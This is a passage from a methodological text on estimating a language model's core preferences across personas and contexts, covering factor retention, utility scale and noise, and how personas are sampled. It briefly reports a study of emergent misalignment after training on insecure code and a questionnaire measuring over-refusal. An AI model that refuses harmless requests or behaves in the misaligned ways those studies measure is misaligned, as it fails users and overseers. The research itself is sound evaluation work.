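Two analysts who agree on an anchor can still report different cores if one retains an extra factor. The number of factors including the core, $K$, affects the core nearest zero, rotated factors, cores identified by zero weights, and the list of invariant contrasts. It doesn't affect the average over contexts, the default assistant's observed profile, or the strongest factor of the uncentred matrix.

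### What an extra factor does to the core

Suppose that a researcher adds a poet, who likes writing poems and dislikes consoling people, to the earlier example with three characters.

| Context | Help with maths | Write a poem | Console a friend | Write an insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 3 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Cynic | 2 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Evil character | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Poet | 2 | 2 | −1 | −3 |

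The average profile is $(1.25, 0.5, 0.5, -2.25)$. Two deviation directions, $(1,0,0,-1)$ and $(0,1,-1,0)$, are enough to reproduce every cell. An analyst who retains only one direction would get the leading component of the column-centred matrix, roughly $(1, 0.13, -0.13, -1)$. It accounts for 84% of the variation between contexts, and the analyst would treat the other 16% as noise.

To find the core nearest zero, take the average profile $\bar y$ and subtract whatever part of it lies along the retained directions. If $f_1,\dots,f_m$ are $m$ directions of length one at right angles to one another, the core is

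$$b_m=\bar y-\sum_{k=1}^{m}(f_k^{\top}\bar y)\,f_k.$$

| Deviation directions | $K$ | Core nearest zero: maths, poem, consoling, insult |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1.25, 0.5, 0.5, −2.25) |
| 1 | 2 | (−0.47, 0.28, 0.72, −0.53) |
| 2 | 3 | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |

If we retain no deviation directions, the core is the average profile, and help with maths is the favourite. If we retain one, consoling a friend is the clear favourite. If we retain two, consoling a friend ties with writing a poem. Many analysts would discard the second direction because it accounts for little of the variation, but with it the core no longer has a single favourite. Adding another direction leaves this core unchanged only if that direction is at right angles to the average profile.

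The default anchor avoids the problem only if the analyst reads the profile straight from the table. With one deviation direction, the fitted profile of the default assistant is $(2.91, 0.71, 0.29, -3.91)$. The default assistant prefers consoling a friend, but this profile ranks the poem higher because the single direction also has to describe the poet.

The number of contexts limits $K$. The contexts' deviations from their average add up to zero, so $C$ contexts can differ along at most $C-1$ directions. The five writing contexts of Trhlik and colleagues allow up to four directions, and the sixteen personas of Gilg and colleagues allow up to fifteen. Retaining all the directions reproduces every cell exactly, including its noise.

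Rotation makes the factors depend on $K$. The components of a singular value decomposition are nested, so the first component is the same whether the analyst keeps one or ten. Rotated factors can split when $K$ rises and merge when it falls. In the earlier varimax example with four contexts, rotation replaced a core and a deviation direction with two separate characters, each present in only two contexts. If the core is the stronger factor and the analyst keeps only one factor, there is nothing to rotate, and that factor is present in every context. In the common factor model, even unrotated factors can change somewhat, because the analyst estimates the unique variances again for each $K$.

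### Parallel analysis

*Parallel analysis*, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the components of the real data with those of random data. For a response matrix with contexts as rows, the steps are as follows:

1. Standardise each item's column and compute the components. The variance of each component is its *eigenvalue*, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of items.
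2. Make a table of the same size whose columns are unrelated, by drawing random numbers or shuffling each column separately, and compute its eigenvalues.
3. Repeat this many times. Record the average, or a high percentile such as the 95th, of the first eigenvalue, then of the second, and so on.
4. Retain the leading components of the real data, stopping at the first whose eigenvalue doesn't exceed its random counterpart.

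Standardising removes the item means, so this procedure counts deviation directions. The analyst has to add one for the core to get $K$.

The comparison with random data matters because an older rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, fails badly on wide tables. With 16 contexts and 500 items, the eigenvalues add up to 500, and at most 15 of them are above zero. They therefore average at least 33 even if the table contains nothing but random numbers, and the older rule would keep practically all of them. For large random tables, the first eigenvalue is approximately

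$$\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{J}{C-1}}\right)^{2},$$

which is about 46 here, or 9% of the variance. The first two components of Gilg and colleagues' sixteen personas together accounted for 52%, so the first accounted for at least 26%. It is very unlikely to be a product of chance.

Parallel analysis can miss real directions when there are few contexts. The table with the poet has no noise and two real directions. If the analyst shuffles each column among the four contexts, the first component is at least as strong as the original table's in about 39% of shuffles. An analyst who used the 95th percentile as the cutoff would therefore retain no deviation directions.

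Large studies have the opposite problem. Parallel analysis tests whether a component is stronger than chance, and with enough data, small but systematic effects pass easily. For example, two items that differ only in wording can produce a component of their own. Passing the test doesn't show that such a component belongs in an account of the model's preferences.

### Information criteria and held-out cells

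A second family of rules rewards fit and penalises complexity. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, defines the two best-known, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, as

$$\text{AIC}=2d-2\ln\hat\ell,\qquad \text{BIC}=d\ln n-2\ln\hat\ell,$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of rows and $\hat\ell$ the highest likelihood that the model can reach. Lower values are better. If a common factor model for $J$ items already has $m$ deviation directions, another one adds $J-m$ parameters. Moving from five to six factors on 19 tests therefore adds 14 parameters. The term $-2\ln\hat\ell$ must fall by more than 28 to improve the AIC and, with 1,000 rows, by more than 97 to improve the BIC.

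A response matrix usually has too few rows for these formulas to be reliable. With 500 items, a second deviation direction adds 499 parameters, which the analyst would have to estimate from perhaps 16 contexts. The usual justifications for both criteria assume many more rows than parameters.

Predicting held-out cells is a more direct test. The analyst hides a random tenth of the cells, fits the model to the rest with $K=1$, then $K=2$ and so on, and compares how well each version predicts the hidden values. Extra factors help at first, because they capture real differences between contexts. Later they mostly fit noise in the visible cells, and the predictions get worse. Hiding a whole row would not work, because it would leave no answers for estimating that context's weights.

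If the cells are utilities fitted from pairwise choices, the analyst should hide choices before fitting the utilities. Otherwise, a hidden utility has already influenced the visible ones through the comparisons used to fit them. Near-duplicate items are also a problem, because a minor factor can predict a hidden item from its near-duplicate. Hiding all items of one kind in some contexts is a harder test and better shows whether a factor is broad.

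An analyst can use held-out fit to choose $K$, but not to choose among rotations with the same $K$. Changing the axes or moving the anchor leaves the prediction for every cell unchanged, including the held-out cells. AIC and BIC have the same limitation, because the likelihood and the number of free parameters are the same for all these solutions. The analyst can still use all three to test a restriction that affects the fit, such as the earlier hypothesis that three technical personas lie on one line.

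### Nineteen factors or five

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) shows how much judgement choosing $K$ can involve. Each of the 25 models rated its agreement with 240 statements about behaviours such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers, and rated every statement 30 times. Contreras had preregistered parallel analysis as the main rule for choosing the number of factors, and it gave 19.

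Most of the 19 factors had three or fewer items with high loadings, and Contreras attributed these factors to quirks of method. The study instead compared solutions with five to nine factors and kept five: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. This solution retained the most items (100 of the 240) and replicated best between two halves of the runs. A sixth factor would have had only two items that clearly supported its label.

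These are sensible reasons to reject 19 factors, which is close to the 24 directions along which 25 models can differ. The treatment of repeated answers may also have inflated the number. The factor analysis used 15 runs from each model, or 375 rows, weighted so that each model counted once. The formula above gives a first eigenvalue of about 3.2 for a random table with 240 items and 375 rows, and about 17 for one with 240 items and 25 rows. A parallel analysis that treats the runs as separate respondents therefore uses a much lower threshold for retaining minor factors.

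The case for exactly five factors is weaker, because five was the smallest number in the comparison. The replication is also limited, since both halves of the runs came from the same 25 models. When Contreras dropped one developer at a time and rotated each new solution towards the original, most factors stayed nearly the same. But without OpenAI's four models, the congruence of the verbosity factor fell to 0.611, even though this rotation tends to increase congruence.

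The factors were also only weakly related to behaviour. Models' scores correlated at only 0.09 on average with human ratings of their open-ended responses, although human ratings correlated at 0.51 with ratings by language-model judges. A factor can therefore recur reliably in questionnaire answers with little evidence that it predicts anything else. And because each row is a different model, an analyst can't infer from the five factors how many directions separate the contexts of a single model.

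The tables in *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) are closer to a response matrix, because all the rows of each came from one model. Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, had five models generate the answers of several hundred imaginary students each to a 44-item questionnaire about motivation and learning strategies. The questionnaire was the same for all five, but parallel analysis suggested a different number of factors depending on the model:

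| Model | Factors suggested |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 6 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 7 |

For GPT-4o, the BIC favoured seven factors, but Vogelsmeier and colleagues chose six, partly because six is closer to the five constructs the questionnaire is meant to measure. For the other four models, the BIC rose with each added factor up to the limit of ten, so it identified no best number within that range, and the researchers relied on parallel analysis.

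In the four-factor solution for Gemini, test anxiety and confidence in one's own ability lie at opposite ends of a single factor, whereas in the five-factor solution for Claude they are separate factors with a correlation of −0.58. This could be a real difference between the models, or it could result from retaining a different number of factors for each. Fitting both tables with four factors and then with five would help to distinguish these explanations.

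### One capability factor or three

Research on capabilities has produced a similar disagreement. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They chose $K$ by the Hull method, which, like the information criteria, balances fit against simplicity. This gave three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance. A Bayesian analysis that estimated the number of factors from the data also found three.

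The fit was nevertheless poor. The CFI, a common fit index, was 0.70, but researchers usually look for at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues blame the small sample, and they caution that the results of any factor analysis depend on the tasks included.

Later work points to a single factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. Ilić and Gignac and Krakauer also found general factors in benchmark scores.

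The findings can be reconciled, because an analyst could describe the same scores as three related abilities or as one general ability with two narrower ones. Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlate at 0.51, 0.43 and 0.22. One broader factor could produce these correlations almost exactly if comprehension were nearly identical to it and the other two factors correlated with it at about 0.43 and 0.51. This doesn't confirm that a general factor exists, because three positive correlations can often be explained this way.

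Differences in tasks and models probably explain much of the rest. Burnell and colleagues' language modelling factor depended largely on four tests of how well a model predicts or judges text. Haznitrama and colleagues selected popular measures of intelligence and practical ability, which are unlikely to include such tests. Burnell and colleagues' sample also mixed models trained to follow instructions with models without this training. Instruction training correlated at −0.50 with language modelling and 0.44 with reasoning, which helps to separate the two factors. It would not help if every model in a sample had received it.

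Kearns analyzed 19 reasoning and language tasks. Parallel analysis suggested five factors, or six after adjusting each score for the model's size. The sixth barely exceeded its random counterpart, so Kearns used five throughout. One factor can dominate even when five are retained. In the ordinary linear version, one accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained.

Kearns argues that the dominant factor mainly reflects the size of the language model, and proposes a statistical model in which size directly influences the capabilities. In that statistical model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But Kearns also transformed the scores to allow for a curved relationship between ability and performance. With the transformation but no term for size, the shares were nearly the same, at 41% and 37%. The transformation therefore appears to have split the dominant factor,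 even though $K$, the tasks and the language models were unchanged.

### Tracing factors as the number grows

An analyst can avoid relying on one value of $K$ by reporting how the solution changes as $K$ increases. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg described a method for this in 2006. The analyst extracts one component, then two, then three, rotating each solution separately, and computes every row's scores on the rotated components. Correlations between the scores at successive values of $K$ show where each component came from. A correlation near 1 means a component stayed nearly the same when $K$ increased. If a component instead correlates at about 0.7 with each of two components in the next solution, it split into two equal parts.

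If the components come from a PCA, the analyst can calculate these correlations without the scores. Let $R_k$ be the rotation at the level with $k$ components. The correlations with the next level are

$$R_k^{\top}\,[\,I_k\;\;0\,]\,R_{k+1},$$

where $I_k$ is the identity matrix and the extra column of zeros stands for the new component. Without rotation, every old component would correlate perfectly with its successor, and no factor would ever split. The splits and mergers therefore depend on the rotation criterion as well as the data, and another criterion could give a different family tree from the same components.

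For a response matrix, the analyst should use uncentred components and compare their weights by cosines, because a core with the same weight everywhere has no variance, which leaves its correlations undefined. In the varimax example, the single factor has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the two that replace it. Someone who saw only the two-factor solution would find two unrelated characters and miss the one profile, visible in the one-factor solution, that runs through all four contexts.

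Goldberg's method doesn't determine where to stop or which level matches the process that produced the answers. The new factors at deeper levels may be mostly noise, so the analyst still needs parallel analysis or held-out cells to set an upper limit. The method also doesn't supply an anchor, but the analyst can fix one and trace the core in the same way, computing it at every $K$ up to that limit. In the example with the poet, this would show that help with maths stops being the favourite as soon as one deviation direction is included, while writing an insult is last or joint last at every $K$.

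## Whether scales and contexts are comparable

Almost every method described so far compares numbers from different rows of the response matrix. An average adds them together, a factor model fits them with common profiles, and an invariant contrast requires them to be equal. These comparisons make sense only if all the rows have the same unit, and the choices don't establish a common unit.

### The unit of a utility

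Suppose that in context $c$ the model values item $x$ at $v_c(x)$, and that the noise in its choices has size $\eta_c$. In the logistic version of the choice formula, it picks $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$P_c(x \succ y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_c(x)-v_c(y))/\eta_c}}.$$

Adding a constant to every value leaves this probability unchanged. So does multiplying the values and the noise by the same number. The analyst therefore recovers only

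$$u_c(x)=\frac{v_c(x)}{\eta_c}+k_c,$$

where $k_c$ is an arbitrary constant. Conventions take care of $k_c$. Zhou and Ackerman, for example, centre each set of fitted utilities on zero. The division by $\eta_c$ remains, and the noise may differ between contexts.

Market researchers face the same problem when they compare groups of consumers. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned that the unit of utility in choice models shrinks as the error variance grows, and that few researchers recognised this. Two groups with the same tastes can therefore appear to have different tastes.

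Take two invented personas, one alert and one distracted, that value four items identically. The distracted persona's choices are twice as noisy.

| | Help with maths | Console a friend | Write a poem | Write an insult | Picks maths over poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, fitted utilities | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 88% |
| Distracted, fitted utilities | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 73% |

The utilities in both rows have the same order and the same ratios between gaps, but those in the second row are half as large. A third persona that answered as carefully as the alert one but cared half as much about everything would also pick maths over the poem 73% of the time. It would match the distracted persona's percentages on every other pair, so we couldn't distinguish the two by collecting more choices.

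Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the unit directly by asking twelve models to choose between investment portfolios with a single letter. They proved that a language model's token sampling is exactly a choice model of this kind, with the temperature setting as the size of the noise. They assumed that a portfolio's value is its expected return minus $\beta$ times a measure of risk, and that a multiplier $\kappa$ converts value into log-odds. Estimates of $\kappa$ varied nearly fortyfold, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4. The risk aversion $\beta$ is a ratio of two coefficients, so $\kappa$ cancels out of it, and it varied only about fourfold.

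Two sizes of Qwen 3 resemble the alert and distracted personas. Both have a $\beta$ of 0.003, but $\kappa$ is 0.632 for the larger model and 0.311 for the smaller. At a temperature of 1, the larger model would choose a portfolio worth five points more than the alternative 96% of the time, and the smaller model would do so 83% of the time. An analyst who compared raw utilities would conclude that the smaller model gives money about half as much weight.

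### How noise changes the core

The alert and distracted personas have the same preferences, yet PCA on the centred columns would find a component that explains 100% of the variation between them. Both value consoling a friend one unit more than writing a poem, but the fitted gap is 1 for one persona and 0.5 for the other, so the comparison is no longer an invariant contrast. The line through the two fitted profiles also passes through zero, so an analyst could report a core with no preferences, as with Model B earlier.

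Noise can change the core's favourite item as well. In the earlier example of a coding tool and a companion app, the model's utilities for debugging, talking through a break-up and writing an advertisement were $(4,1,1)$ in the first and $(1,4,-2)$ in the second. With equal weights, debugging and the break-up tied. If the companion app's choices become twice as noisy, its fitted utilities fall to $(0.5,2,-1)$. The average is now $(2.25,1.5,0)$, and debugging wins. In general, apart from a constant,

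$$\sum_c p_c\,u_c(x)=\sum_c \frac{p_c}{\eta_c}\,v_c(x),$$

so doubling the noise in a context has the same effect as halving its weight.

The strongest factor changes even more. After subtracting each row's mean, the original profiles are $(2,-1,-1)$ for the coding tool and $(0,3,-3)$ for the companion app. These are at right angles, so the strongest factor is the profile with the larger sum of squares, which is the companion app's (18 against 6). Doubling the noise cuts the 18 to 4.5, so the coding tool's profile becomes the strongest factor.

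### Standardising, shared noise and ranks

Analysts can standardise each row to the same variance, assume that all contexts have the same noise, or replace utilities with ranks. The table shows these remedies applied to the two products. Standardised rows and ranks give the same results at either noise level.

| Treatment | Favourite in the average | Strongest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Shared noise assumed, and true | Tie between debugging and the break-up | Companion app's profile |
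| Shared noise assumed, but the companion app is twice as noisy | Debugging, by 0.75 | Coding tool's profile |
| Rows standardised | Debugging, by 0.45 | Undetermined |
| Ranks | Debugging, by a quarter of a rank | Companion app's profile |

Gilg and colleagues standardised utilities within each persona when they compared preferences by topic, because each fit determines utilities only up to a shift and a scale. Correlations between contexts do not depend on either, so mismatched units do not explain the low correlations between their personas. But standardising also removes real differences in intensity. It gives the coding tool's milder preferences as much influence as the companion app's, which is why debugging ranks first in the table. It also makes the two rows equally large, so neither is the strongest factor. The worst case is a persona that answers at random, whose fitted utilities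 are small and consist of sampling error. Standardising enlarges them until they count as much as any other row's.

Comparing raw utilities from separately fitted contexts assumes that the contexts share the same noise. Using the same temperature equalises the randomness of sampling, but a persona prompt could still change $\kappa$. Buchanan and Foster assume that $\kappa$ is constant across prompts, but one of their tests gives reason for doubt. They added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two in both return and risk, which should not affect the odds between those two. On an index where 1 means no effect, the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in the log-odds. Yet every model consistently favoured portfolios that were better in both respects, and preference cycles were rare. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order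 of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not. Since adding an inferior option can change the intensity this much, a prompt to act as a villain probably can too.

The analyst could instead estimate the noise. In simulations, *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) found that fixing the noise at a wrong value made the errors in the utilities highly sensitive to that value, and it recommends estimating both together. Estimating both requires another way to fix the unit, such as a pair of reference items whose gap in utility the analyst sets to 1 in every context. It is difficult to find two items whose gap is the same for an assistant and a sadist.

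Testing whether two contexts differ only in scale is easier. The analyst fits both contexts with one set of utilities and a single multiplier, then checks whether separate utilities fit significantly better. With 50 items, separate utilities use 48 more parameters. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes a similar debate about consumers, in which some researchers attribute much of the apparent variety in tastes to differences in how randomly people choose. It proposes a model that allows for differences in both taste and randomness. If separate utilities do not fit significantly better, the two contexts have the same preferences up to intensity, but the multiplier could still reflect either noise or indifference.

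Stretching the scale doesn't change ranks, so they suit data in which order is more stable than intensity. But adjacent items are one rank apart whether the gap between them is trivial or enormous. Ranks also depend on which other items are in the study, since adding five items that fall between two others moves those two five ranks further apart. A sensible check for an auditor is to compute the core from both raw and standardised utilities and see whether the comparisons that matter change.

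### What repeated sampling can separate

Repeated answers are most informative when they are ratings, because the labels on a rating scale provide a unit. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had each of 15 models play 100 personas. Each persona rated the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire from 0 to 5. The researchers asked each persona every question ten times at a temperature of 0.1.

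Let $\mu_{pq}$ and $\sigma_{pq}$ be the mean and standard deviation of the repeated ratings that persona $p$ gives to question $q$. With $P$ personas and $Q$ questions, variation within and between personas is

$$\bar\sigma=\frac{1}{PQ}\sum_{p,q}\sigma_{pq},\qquad S=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_q \operatorname{SD}_p(\mu_{pq}),$$

where $\operatorname{SD}_p$ is the standard deviation across personas. The paper calls $1/\bar\sigma$ robustness and $S$ susceptibility.

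Variation within personas differed 33-fold between models, from 0.009 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.31 for DeepSeek V3. Variation between personas differed only 1.6-fold, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Robustness (low variation within personas) and susceptibility (high variation between personas) were almost uncorrelated across models (−0.03). A model can therefore give nearly the same answers each time it plays one role and very different answers when it plays another. The within-persona figures also depend on the temperature. In Costa and colleagues' calculations for five OpenAI models, raising the temperature reduced robustness much faster than it changed susceptibility.

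*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) used the same design on four models before and after training on insecure code. Variation between personas rose by 70% on average and robustness fell by 75%. Robustness also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so much of the loss comes from fine-tuning of any kind. But when repeated ratings disagreed after secure training, they usually spanned a single point, as if varying around a stable answer. After insecure training, 49–74% of the disagreements spanned two points or more, depending on the model. A personality questionnaire gave similar results for GPT-4o.

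Ratings also have scale problems. GPT-4o gave the highest or lowest possible rating 19% of the time before training on insecure code and 73% afterwards. As Costa and Vicente acknowledge, moving answers towards the ends of the scale increases the distance between personas even if they still disagree about the same things, so the 70% rise may partly reflect a change in how the model uses the scale. In the earlier study, one persona's average ratings on all five moral foundations were 0.9 to 1.2 points lower than those given without a persona. The persona may care less about morality in general, or it may just give lower ratings. Forced choices between the same considerations would hardly show the difference.

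Repeating a choice question makes the percentages more precise but can't separate the size of the preference gap from the amount of noise. Asking a thousand times might show that a persona picks maths over the poem 73% of the time, but a gap of 1 with ordinary noise and a gap of 2 with doubled noise would both produce that result.

Repeating one prompt also reproduces any stable habit that has nothing to do with preferences. When Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios labelled A and B, several chose the same label nearly every time. Swapping the options exposes this habit, but pooling the choices from both orders makes a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose that a model prefers $x$ by 1 in log-odds and that being listed first adds 3, so that it picks the first of two equal options 95% of the time. It will pick $x$ 98% of the time when $x$ comes first and 12% when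 it comes second. The pooled share is 55%, which gives a utility gap of only 0.2. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders, as Buchanan and Foster do, recovers the gap of 1. With pooled choices, a persona that made the model more prone to pick the first option would seem to weaken all of its preferences.

### Whether personas are exchangeable

Even with a common unit, results from the contexts in a study generalize to other contexts only if the studied contexts are a fair sample. The usual assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that before seeing the answers, the analyst has no reason to expect anything different from one context than from another. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies this assumption to the prompts researchers use to evaluate models. Messing treats items and prompt variants as random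 draws from larger sets, but treats models and temperatures as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately.

On this account, prompt variants are exchangeable only if they measure the same thing. They must keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method the same. In one of Messing's examples, four variants on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut many responses off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded the variant because it failed the requirement for exchangeability.

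Paraphrases can be exchangeable, since the researcher writes them to mean the same thing. Whether personas can be depends on what the study is meant to measure. If the target is what the model prefers whatever role it plays, averaging out persona effects as error assumes that such preferences exist, which is the point in dispute. If the target is what the model prefers in a role drawn at random from some collection, then randomly drawn roles are exchangeable however much they differ. The hundred personas in the moral studies come close to this, because they are the first hundred entries in a list drawn from a much larger published collection. The personas of Gilg and colleagues don't, because the researchers selected them to have different preferences. The default assistant isn't exchangeable with personas under either target, because it is a context of special interest, like the models and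 temperatures that Messing treats as fixed.

Random sampling of roles also changes how certain an analyst can be. Messing notes that some benchmarks report intervals that cover only repeated runs, and advises readers to treat these as lower bounds on the uncertainty. In the moral ratings, the average of Claude Sonnet 4.5's thousand ratings for a typical question has a standard error of about 0.0003 points if only the repetitions vary, but about 0.075, or 250 times as large, if the personas are a random sample. Intervals that cover only repeated runs are most misleading for the models whose ratings vary least between runs.

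Refusals can make the sample of personas less random. Costa and colleagues excluded a persona from a model's results if the model failed to give a valid rating for even one question, so the set of personas differs between models. Such exclusions were rare for moral questions. In a study of harmful tasks, the excluded personas might be the ones whose preferences differ most from the assistant's.

### Changing the sample without changing the model

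Duplicating a context can change the core, as the ten copies of the evil character did earlier. If a researcher replaced the one coding tool with four nearly identical ones, debugging would have the highest average and the coding tool's profile would become the strongest factor, even though the model's preferences in each product would not change.

Duplicating items can have a similar effect. For example, one persona might care only about subject matter, valuing a maths task at 2 and a history task at −2, while another cares only about harm, valuing a kind message at 3 and a cruel one at −3. Each is indifferent to the other's items. The sums of squares are 8 and 18, so the strongest factor concerns harm. If the researcher includes three similar maths tasks and three similar history tasks instead of one of each, the first sum rises to 24, and the strongest factor concerns subject matter. The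 average and default profiles are more robust to this, because adding items changes the raw values of existing items only by a shift common to all of them. Standardising the rows removes this robustness, because extra items change each row's variance.

The mix of items also affects how much contexts appear to agree. The earlier personas that shared only a dislike of harmful tasks correlated at 0.26 when a tenth of the tasks were harmful, but would correlate at 0.50 if half were.

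Analysts can measure this dependence by resampling items as well as contexts. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) fits persona effects on one set of questions and evaluates them on another, resampling both sets and refitting each time. Near-duplicate items should stay in the same split, as with held-out cells.

### One declared population or several

Declaring a population of contexts and items makes the core well defined and determines what the analyst should sample and how wide the interval should be. A company that wants to know how its own product will behave has an obvious population in its conversation records. An outside auditor often has no such records, and the population can change as soon as users find a new use for the model.

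A developer could also try several populations and declare only the one with the most reassuring core. Messing measured a similar risk on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that compares chatbots in pairs. If one language model with one prompt graded the comparisons, a developer who tested 27 variants and published only the best score could expect to gain 56 rating points. Averaging over three graders and five prompts reduced the expected gain to 32 points. An analyst estimating a core should choose the population in advance, as with the list of anchors, and avoid relying on a few contexts.

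Reporting results for several populations, such as ordinary use, a broad collection of personas and a set of hostile roles, shows readers how much the core depends on the choice of population. But readers may get conflicting answers with no guidance on which to use.

For a decision about a particular deployment, one population chosen in advance is more useful than several, and the analyst can add results for hostile roles as a stress test. A claim about a model in general needs several populations, because a single one is hard to defend. In both cases the analyst should publish the rows of the response matrix along with the core, as Costa and colleagues did with their ratings for every persona and question, so that readers can apply other weights.
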